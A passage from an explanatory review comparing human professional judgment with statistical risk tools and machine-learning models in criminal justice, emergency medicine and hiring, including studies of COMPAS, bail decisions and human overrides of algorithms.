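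This largely answers the objection that the tools had done better only because the comparisons were poor. But a statistically significant advantage can still be small. The table shows the average AUCs from Mossman's analysis and three later ones. James Bonta and colleagues studied offenders with mental disorders, Laura Guy studied tools for assessing violence, and Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon studied sexual offenders.

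| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Judgment | Tool or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossman (1994) | Violence | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Bonta and colleagues (1998) | Violence | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Bonta and colleagues (1998) | Any offense | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Guy (2008) | Any offense | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) | Violence | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) | Any offense | 0.53 | 0.75 |
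| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) | Sexual offense | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The gap ranges from 0.04 to 0.22, with a median of 0.10. Judgment did best in Mossman's analysis, possibly because it included all six studies that followed people for a week or less. Predicting what a patient will do in the next few days may be easier than predicting what they will do over the next five years.

All of these gaps come from indirect comparisons. The two older meta-analyses that compared people and formulas on the same cases also suggest a modest lead for formulas. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a d of 0.17 in four studies of offending, which is about eight percentage points if roughly half of the predictions are correct. Grove and colleagues' forensic result would be about nine points if the printed 0.89 is a misprint for 0.089. These two results share several studies, and few of the models had been tested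 on new cases, so the true lead could be smaller.

A gap of about 0.10 would still be useful. Suppose 30 of 100 released prisoners will reoffend, and a probation office can supervise 30 people closely. A random choice would include 9 of the reoffenders. With Guy's averages, and again assuming bell curves, unaided judgment would include about 11 and a tool about 14.

### Checklists that leave the conclusion to a person

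Many modern tools fall between Meehl's two categories. Skeem (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, describes a continuum from completely unstructured judgment to fully rule-based assessment. An unaided professional decides which facts matter, how to measure them and how to combine them, whereas an actuarial tool has fixed rules for all three. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), for example, turns 12 items into a score that places a person in one of nine risk categories.

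Structured professional judgment is a compromise in which a checklist specifies which facts to rate and how, but a person draws the conclusion. The HCR-20, a widely used example, has 20 items. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence, and the rest concern current mental state and future circumstances. The assessor rates every item and then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high. Because no formula determines this last step, it is still clinical judgment by Meehl's definition, and the assessor can give one item extra weight or take account of the support a patient will have after release.

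Researchers can also add up the same 20 ratings and compare the total with the assessor's conclusion, which makes these tools a good test of Meehl's question. Such comparisons are rare. The few on young sexual offenders, cited in *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, found the two methods about equally accurate. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, Guy found that structured judgment did about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers used the assessors' conclusions instead of total scores. The average AUCs were 0.68 and 0.67, respectively.

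For sexual offenses, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found a less favorable result, with AUCs of 0.63 for structured judgment and 0.68 for actuarial tools. But the first figure comes from only six studies, and the second from 81. In a more recent field study, *Predictive validity of SVR-20, RSVP, HCR-20, PCL-R* (2025), clinicians' summary ratings had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the type of offense and the follow-up period. The study also found that the predicted rates of sexual reoffending were too high.

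Structured judgment may predict about as well as formulas because the checklist largely determines the assessor's judgment. An assessor who has just rated 20 relevant items will probably call someone with many high ratings a high risk, which is close to adding up the ratings with equal weights. If so, these results support Dawes's view that choosing and coding the right information matters more than weighting it. They do not show that professional discretion improves a forecast, though discretion may help in planning treatment.

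### Untrained people against COMPAS

A widely reported experiment suggested that a risk tool might predict reoffending no better than untrained people. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested COMPAS, a commercial program that uses 137 pieces of information about a defendant. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998.

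Dressel and Farid used public records on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. They recruited 400 people online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Participants found out after every answer whether they had been right. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

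The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65%. Since police rearrested about 48% of the defendants, predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been right 52% of the time. When Dressel and Farid took a majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. Telling a second group of participants the defendants' race made almost no difference. A formula with only two predictors, age and the number of prior convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

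COMPAS tied with a vote of 20 untrained people, and headline writers reported that the software was no better than untrained people. But a court usually has one judge, and Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS was significantly more accurate than individual participants. They also argue that the experiment helped the participants by leaving out irrelevant facts and training them with feedback. They speculate that some participants may have looked up the best predictors of crime to earn the bonus, but offer no evidence that anyone did.

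Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed the data and reported that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Bansak took this as a warning against relying on any one person. But 400 equally skilled people making only 50 predictions each would have shown nearly as wide a range by chance.

Bansak also treated the share of participants who predicted a new crime as the group's estimate of the probability. These estimates were too extreme, and two statistical models matched the actual rates of reoffending much better. However, the share can be extreme even when each participant is unsure. If all 20 people think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer "yes", and the group will seem certain. Asking each person for a probability would have been a fairer test.

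Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) did this in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They recruited 645 people online, who made 32,250 predictions on a 30-point probability scale and earned more for accurate ones. They randomly chose which participants would receive feedback. They used the Florida defendants again, and asked some participants to predict arrests for violent crime instead, which were much rarer. The table shows how often the predictions were right, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". For participants with feedback, it covers only the last 10 of their 50 answers, to allow time for learning.

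| Outcome | Rate of rearrest | People, no feedback | People, feedback | COMPAS | New regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
| Violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

In the experiment, people and COMPAS again predicted reoffending of any kind almost equally well, and feedback made little difference. For violent crime, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS. They predicted too many violent rearrests, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare these were. Participants who received feedback learned to answer "no" more often.

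The 29-point gap for violent crime exaggerates the difference in skill. COMPAS was no more accurate than predicting "no" for every defendant, which would also have been right 89% of the time.

Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, using two other groups of offenders and another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). When participants saw only a person's age, sex and number of past arrests, they generally identified high-risk people about as well as the tool and a new regression. Other participants also read about ten risk factors, such as employment and drug use. Among 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail, the half that these participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned. A random half would have contained 50%. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for a regression based on the same facts the participants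 saw. In a smaller group of 311 offenders, it was 57% for the participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

The participants were about as accurate with the extra facts as without them, but the regression made much better use of them. This may explain why Dressel and Farid found a near-tie. If age and criminal record contain most of the useful information, almost anyone can combine them reasonably well, and a tool with 137 inputs has little room to do better.

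Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* reports Dressel and Farid's reply, in which Farid argues that feedback made the experiment more realistic because judges and probation officers have years of experience that online participants lack. But Lin and colleagues note that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released. Without that feedback, experience can't correct a judge who overestimates risk. Experience might be more useful to probation officers, who see some of the people they supervise fail. None of these experiments tested professionals, so the 2025 meta-analysis is much better evidence about them.

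### How accurate the tools are

Dressel also told Scientific American that accuracy of 65% to 70% is too low for decisions that can keep someone in jail. Recent reviews confirm that the tools are only moderately accurate. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. For violent reoffending, the average AUC was 0.64 for the Static-99 (a tool for sexual offenders) and 0.69 for both the VRAG and the HCR-20. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 scored 0.72 on their own. Only three studies tested them separately, so this is not clearly better than the full tool's 0.69, but there is no sign that the other ten items improved the forecasts.

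Tools that police use do about as well. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, combined 29 studies of 256,125 people and found average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the outcome. The average was lowest for violence between intimate partners, which these tools are most often used to predict. Some newer tools did better.

Even these figures may be somewhat too high. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of their 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only one had checked whether a tool's stated probabilities matched the actual rates. Palo Alto University cites a 2013 analysis in which predictive validity was about twice as high in studies by a tool's own designers as in independent studies. Ogonah and colleagues avoided that problem by averaging only independent tests.

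Most studies also measure reoffending by arrests or convictions, which depend partly on the police. Sharad Goel, one of Lin's coauthors, told Scientific American that arrests for minor crimes depend on where police patrol, which is mostly in minority neighborhoods. A tool may therefore predict arrests better than it predicts crime. The same problem affects professionals' predictions when researchers check them against arrest records.

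The tools have not eliminated the false alarms that discredited clinicians in the 1980s. About 12% of patients who leave secure hospitals are convicted of a new violent offense within two years. Suppose a tool with an AUC of 0.69 flags the 200 patients it rates as highest risk out of 1,000. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 48 of the 200 would be convicted of a violent offense, and the other 152 would be false alarms. The tool would also miss 72 of the 120 patients who were convicted, though it would still find twice as many of them as a random choice of 200 patients.

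## Comparing a model with decisions already made

Judges and doctors make millions of decisions that depend on predictions, and economists have begun to compare records of these decisions with statistical models. The records show professionals doing their normal work, and the samples are far larger than psychologists could recruit. But judges and doctors rarely write down their predictions, and their decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe.

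### Missing outcomes

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. If a judge releases someone, the court learns whether that person appears. But a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right to jail them. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, exist only for the cases in which a decision-maker allowed them to occur.

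Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because judges also see the person in the courtroom. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of judges who jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo. If the tattoo is a good sign of risk and the data don't include it, young defendants will look safe because the judges released only those without tattoos. A model trained on these data will then favor releasing all young defendants, and we will miss the harm if we assume that the jailed ones would have behaved like the released ones.

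Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the psychologists who compared experts with formulas largely ignored this problem. It may have made some experts, such as the Pennsylvania parole interviewers, look worse than they were.

### Lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed dates. They tested it on about 111,000 other cases. Its AUC among released defendants was 0.71, similar to that of the better risk tools for violence.

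The judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those they released missed court. The judges may have recognized this risk and released these defendants anyway because they considered jail very harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was so from one judge's decisions, so they compared lenient judges with strict ones.

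In New York, a case goes to whichever judge is working in the courtroom at the time. Judges who work in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week therefore see similar defendants on average, almost as they would under random assignment. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 61%.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. By jailing 10 more people, the strict judge prevents 3 missed court dates. Now suppose the model picks the 10 riskiest people among the 90 whom the lenient judge released. Because all 90 were released, the court knows which of them missed court. If 6 of those 10 did, jailing them would have left 12 missed court dates, 3 fewer than under the strict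 judge, with the same number of people in jail. Picking 10 of the 90 at random would have prevented about 2.

This calculation doesn't require guessing how a jailed person would have behaved. The table shows the actual results, averaged over the four stricter fifths of judges and compared with the most lenient fifth.

| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Increase in share of defendants jailed | Drop in missed court dates |
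|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model, with the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Model, with the same drop in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The stricter judges jailed extra people from the whole range of predicted risk. If they had only jailed people at a lower level of predicted risk, the extra people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have jailed all their extra people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

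The model starts from the lenient judges' decisions, so it may succeed partly because those judges are unusually good at spotting dangers that the data do not include. If so, the people they release should be safer than people with similar records whom stricter judges release. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model only on defendants released by the lenient judges and applied it to those released by the others. Its predictions matched the actual rates well, which makes this explanation unlikely.

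### Deciding every case by the model

A court that relied fully on the model would also release some people whom judges now jail, and how they would behave is unknown. So for this simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under the judges, 264 of every 1,000 defendants went to jail and 113 missed court. If a court using the model had jailed the same number, about 85 would have missed court, 24.7% fewer. Alternatively, it could have jailed only 154 people, about 42% fewer, with the same 113 missing court.

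The paper's abstract calls the first result a reduction in crime, but "crime" in the New York analysis means failing to appear in court. Re-arrests would have fallen by 11%.

To find out how much depends on the assumption about jailed defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The model then kept 58% of its advantage in missed dates and 44% of its advantage in jailing, which means about 14% fewer missed dates or 19% fewer people in jail. The advantage survives because most of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released and whose outcomes are known.

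The New York judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so the model was compared with judges who had some statistical help. In national data on 151,461 people charged with felonies, the model could have reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by 19% with the same amount of jailing, or reduced jailing by 25% without increasing either. These data didn't identify the judges, so nobody could repeat the comparison of lenient and strict ones. All of these simulations depend on judges following the model in every case, although real judges often depart from a tool's advice.

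A court might prefer a formula that a judge can work out on paper. In 2020 Jung and colleagues proposed a way to build one for pretrial release, which *Psychological AI* describes as "select-regress-and-round". A statistician selects a few predictors, fits a regression to past cases and rounds the weights. If the regression gave a weight of 0.9 for being under 25 and 2.1 for each earlier missed court date, the rule would give one point for being under 25 and two for each missed date. Because of the flat maximum, rounding should barely change how the rule ranks defendants, and with few past cases it could reduce overfitting.

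Kleinberg and colleagues report that, in the New York data, their complex model's gains over the judges were 25% larger than those of a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The regression, which was still more elaborate than a points rule, would therefore have reduced missed court dates by about 20% instead of 25%. The complex model was most useful for finding the riskiest defendants.

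### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. A missed blockage can kill, but the tests cost thousands of dollars and the most definitive one is invasive. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts about each patient, such as past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom on arrival.

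Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and about 15% of those tests led to a stent or heart surgery. That share was 1% among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk and 55% among the tenth with the highest. For the lowest-risk fifth, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for what is worth paying. This part of the study has no missing outcomes, because the doctors had tested all of these patients.

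Untested patients are harder to study. Doctors tested only 38% of patients even in the group with the highest predicted risk, but they may have had good reasons to skip the rest. They clearly had valuable information that the model lacked. They could see the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the model did not use. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The original model also implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would produce ten times as many positive results as the doctors had found, which is implausible.

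Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the model only to pick out patients whom doctors might have missed, then counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a blockage among them within 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such events is above 2%. Among untested patients whose predicted risk matched that of the top fifth of tested patients, 8.3% had such an event. Some of the patients whom doctors left untested were therefore at high risk, although this group made up less than 1% of all untested patients.

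The doctors might have recognized the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. In that case they would normally have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps them choose medicines. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who had received neither the heart tests nor an ECG. The rate of serious events among these patients was 4.3%, still more than twice the guideline level. The doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in them.

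The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and which team a patient sees depends largely on when the patient arrives. For patients overall, arriving during a shift that tested more made no clear difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third. Attributing this reduction to testing assumes that the shifts did not differ in other ways that affect survival. Patients' predicted risk did differ slightly between shifts, but by far too little to explain the difference in deaths.

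Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that doctors make mistakes that a model can help to find. In their conservative simulation of better testing, the total number of tests would fall by 47%, yet 29% of the remaining tests would go to patients whom doctors do not currently test. They do not show that the model alone would make better decisions than doctors, and the ECG results suggest that it would badly overestimate some patients' risk. Their findings therefore need not conflict with the studies in which emergency doctors did about as well as diagnostic rules.

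### Aims other than the predicted outcome

Even a perfect prediction doesn't determine what to do. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) separate prediction from judgment, by which they mean working out how good or bad each possible result would be. (Meehl's clinical judgment, by contrast, is a way of predicting.) Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment that may be fraudulent.

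Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $100 and refusing a genuine one costs $10 in goodwill. The bank should refuse any payment with a risk of fraud above 10/110, or about 9%. If refusing a genuine payment costs $25 instead, the limit rises to 25/125, or 20%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 15% risk in the first case and approve it in the second, although the prediction is the same. Agrawal and colleagues assume that machines can supply the prediction but that people have to work out the costs.

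A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but have other aims, such as keeping a parent with their children. A model that predicts only missed court dates could seem better than the judge while doing worse on the judge's other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because the law limits what judges may consider when making them. They say their method would not work for sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

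The researchers also checked whether a model focused on missed court dates would undermine other aims that bail judges might have, such as preventing violence and promoting racial equality. In the simulation, re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery fell by 13%. A model trained to predict those crimes could have reduced them by 57% without jailing more people. Minorities' share of the jail population rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, and a version of the model that kept it from rising prevented almost as many missed court dates.

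The data did not include family or work circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Researchers gave statistical guidelines to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, and those judges' decisions moved closer to the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already making the decisions they wanted would have ignored the guidelines.

More recent evidence weakens this argument. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks recommendations may reduce judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who followed official advice is easier to defend. So the Philadelphia judges could have changed their decisions without learning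 anything about risk.

Fear of blame could also explain why judges jail some low-risk defendants, but it poorly explains why the same courts release people with a risk above 50%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer make a similar argument about doctors. A hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to test too many people, but not to overlook the patients who need a test most.

### Tests that allow for different aims

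*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) shows that decisions alone can never prove a mistake. If a judge may value the release of each kind of defendant differently, any pattern of decisions is consistent with some set of aims. The same is true if jailed defendants could have behaved in any way had they been released. A test for mistakes therefore has to limit both what the judge may value and how jailed defendants might have behaved.

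Rambachan limits the aims a judge could have by assuming that only certain facts, such as age, affect how much the judge wants to release someone. Other facts, such as earlier missed court dates, can matter only because they help predict what the defendant will do. A judge may then set different risk thresholds for young and older defendants, but should apply the same threshold to all young defendants.

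Lenient judges' records can be used to set an upper limit on how many of the defendants jailed by stricter judges would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants, all young and with short criminal records. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed court, the total would be 28. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. So at most 22 of the 40 defendants the strict judge jailed, or 55%, would have missed court.

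Suppose the strict judge also releases some young defendants with long records, and 65% of them miss court. The judge has then released a group with an average risk of 65% while jailing another group whose average risk is at most 55%. No single risk threshold for young defendants can justify both decisions, even if the judge learned something useful in the courtroom, so the judge must have misjudged the risks.

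Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 busiest judges in the same New York records, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. They tried several assumptions about which facts affect a judge's aims, including race, age and whether the charge was a felony. At least five of the 25 judges (20%) made systematic mistakes, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

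The 20% is a minimum, because the test detects only mistakes that none of the permitted aims could explain. But it could also count deliberate leniency as a mistake. A judge may be reluctant to jail people in a particular family situation, which the data do not include. If those people also tend to miss court, the judge will seem to have underestimated their risk. Rambachan and Ludwig add that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so today's judges may decide differently.

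Rambachan is less optimistic than Kleinberg and colleagues about letting a model decide every case. He scored decisions by a weighted average of missed court dates and jailing, using the least favorable assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved if released. When the model replaced error-prone judges only in the very low-risk and very high-risk cases where they made mistakes, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better. When it decided all of their cases, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight jailing received.

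According to Rambachan, the comparison by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that all judges have the same aims and equally good private information, and that their aims do not depend on who the defendant is. Rambachan drops these assumptions and examines each judge separately. His approach gives better support for using a model in the clearest cases than for replacing judges altogether.

### Sources of the mistakes

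Kleinberg and colleagues also tested Goldberg's idea of replacing judges with a model of their own decisions. They trained a model to predict whom judges would jail, then compared three ways of choosing the same number of people to jail in addition to those the most lenient judges had jailed. The second most lenient fifth of judges reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The model of the judges would have reduced them by 13.4%, and the model trained on outcomes by 20.1%.

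Models of individual judges also outperformed the actual decisions, so averaging opinions can be at most part of the reason a model based on many judges does well. The success of the individual models suggests that whatever the judges noticed beyond the recorded facts, such as a defendant's manner or clothing, made their decisions worse on average. Judges were least consistent about high-risk defendants, jailing some and treating others with equally high predicted risk as if they were safe.

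The emergency doctors seem to have considered too few facts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models of heart risk that used more and more variables. The one that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best matched the doctors' decisions used only 49. The doctors gave most of those 49 roughly the right weight, but they gave too much to chest pain. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than others with the same predicted risk.

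Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study is good evidence that doctors neglect many weak but useful signs. Doctors could also overfit, as Camerer suggested people do, and see patterns that aren't there. The study doesn't rule this out, because it compared the doctors only with models trained to predict actual test results. If a doctor also followed an elaborate rule with no predictive value, none of these models would have included it.

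Doctors with more years of practice tested fewer low-risk patients and more high-risk ones, though Mullainathan and Obermeyer caution that this is only a correlation. Grove and colleagues had found that experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas. But emergency doctors often learn within hours whether a test was positive, which may help them improve with experience. They get no test result for a patient who goes home untested, so experience may reduce unnecessary tests more than missed cases.

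## Letting people adjust the formula

Every formula leaves out some facts, and occasionally a rare one is decisive. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case. Recht recounts Meehl's example of a table that gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the table and put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such facts, but he ended his 1954 book with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word." A clinician who says "this one is different" is making a prediction, and we can count how often such predictions come true. Meehl thought we should ignore the clinician's claim if the clinician does worse than the table even in these cases.

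The professor's leg is an unusually easy case, because anyone can see the cast and tell that it will prevent a trip to the movies. A parole officer who overrides a risk score because a prisoner seems sincere has much weaker grounds. If a useful fact comes up often, the formula can include it, as Einhorn's did with the pathologists' ratings. People are most needed for facts so rare that we can't estimate their weight from past cases.

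### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a formula that predicts yes or no is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. A person overrides it in 100 of the 1,000 and is right in 40 of them. There are only two possible answers, so the formula would have been right in the other 60. The overrides correct 40 errors and introduce 60, so accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. The overrides would have to be right 50% of the time to keep accuracy at 70%.

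This person has some ability to spot the formula's mistakes. The formula is wrong in 30% of cases, so random overrides would be right about 30 times in 100, and this person's are right 40 times. These overrides still do more harm than good. Better formulas are harder to improve in this way. If a formula is right 90% of the time, the person has to find cases in which it fails five times as often as usual to break even.

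The break-even point changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm, changing a "no" to a "yes" helps on average when such changes are right more than 25% of the time, while changing a "yes" to a "no" has to be right more than 75% of the time. But a formula built to weigh the mistakes this way would already predict "yes" more often, which leaves less for the person to correct.

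Meehl's count also requires many cases. With 100 overrides, the share that are right has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 40 right out of 100 is only just distinguishable from a true rate of 50%.

### Changing an offender's risk level

Many risk tools let staff override an offender's assigned risk level. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of this practice, with eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analyzed overridden offenders separately, the average AUC for these offenders fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it. The overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.638 to 0.711 and 0.540 to 0.646), but both estimates describe the same people, so the drop is probably real.

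The loss across all offenders must be smaller, because staff leave most risk levels unchanged. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* studied a tool used in Ontario and found that staff changed the level in 15.4% of cases. They raised it in 94.1% of those cases, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

Raising offenders' risk levels can lower the AUC even if staff are right that these people are dangerous. The AUC would not change if staff moved everyone up one level, but moving both a medium-risk and a high-risk offender to the top level erases the tool's distinction between them. Overrides in Ontario also varied with the type of offense, so staff may sometimes have been considering how serious a new crime would be rather than how likely it was.

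Closer supervision also makes overrides harder to judge. As with hospital patients whom staff consider dangerous, it could prevent a crime and make a correct override look mistaken. But it could also help a probation officer detect violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make the override look better than it was.

### Managers who hired against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. Half of the workers left within 99 days, although the firms paid for several weeks of training. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired before.

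Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each of 445 managers went against the test. Suppose 10 green and 10 yellow applicants want five jobs, and a manager hires four greens and one yellow. That counts as six exceptions, one for each green left unhired when the yellow was hired. Hiring five yellows would have produced 50 exceptions, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. The average rate for the managers in the study was 22%.

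Workers left sooner when their managers went against the test more often. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with 6% to 7% less time in the job. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The test also helped less where managers often ignored it. It increased time in the job by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

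The firms' records did not include job offers, so a manager would appear to have made exceptions if the green applicants had all turned the job down. The result was similar when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all the greens had declined. They also compared the applicants hired as exceptions with those who were passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

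In the six firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions increased it, as they might have if managers had accepted shorter stays in return for harder workers. They caution that managers may have more useful knowledge when hiring for complex jobs. The managers in this study also did not usually supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

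### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Some people may still override a formula well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for such people among 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

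A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may be more lenient without disagreeing about who is risky. So Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. The judge had detained some of those defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how often they would have missed court or been rearrested if released.

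To do this, they relied on cases going to judges almost at random. For all defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released. About 14.7% would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had released everyone, compared with 13.8% if it had released only those the algorithm recommended releasing.

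On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random.

The comparison with random overrides is less certain than the one with the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues describe the 2.4 points as a 15% increase, which implies an average misconduct rate of about 16% among released defendants. That is higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants, so the people in jail would have been less likely to commit misconduct than those the judges released. Bail may partly explain this odd result, since some defendants stayed in jail only because they could not pay it. The 14.7% is also an extrapolation with a standard error of one point, so the true figure could be close to 16%.

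The remaining 10% of judges, or about six people, did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for defendants with similar records. They had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

To find out what these judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues used a version of Goldberg's method, modeling the judges' release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs, so the better judges seem to have benefited from information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the other judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

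The weaker judges also reacted strongly to irrelevant events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

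Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would require identifying them reliably. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that, even with an average of about 600 cases each.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

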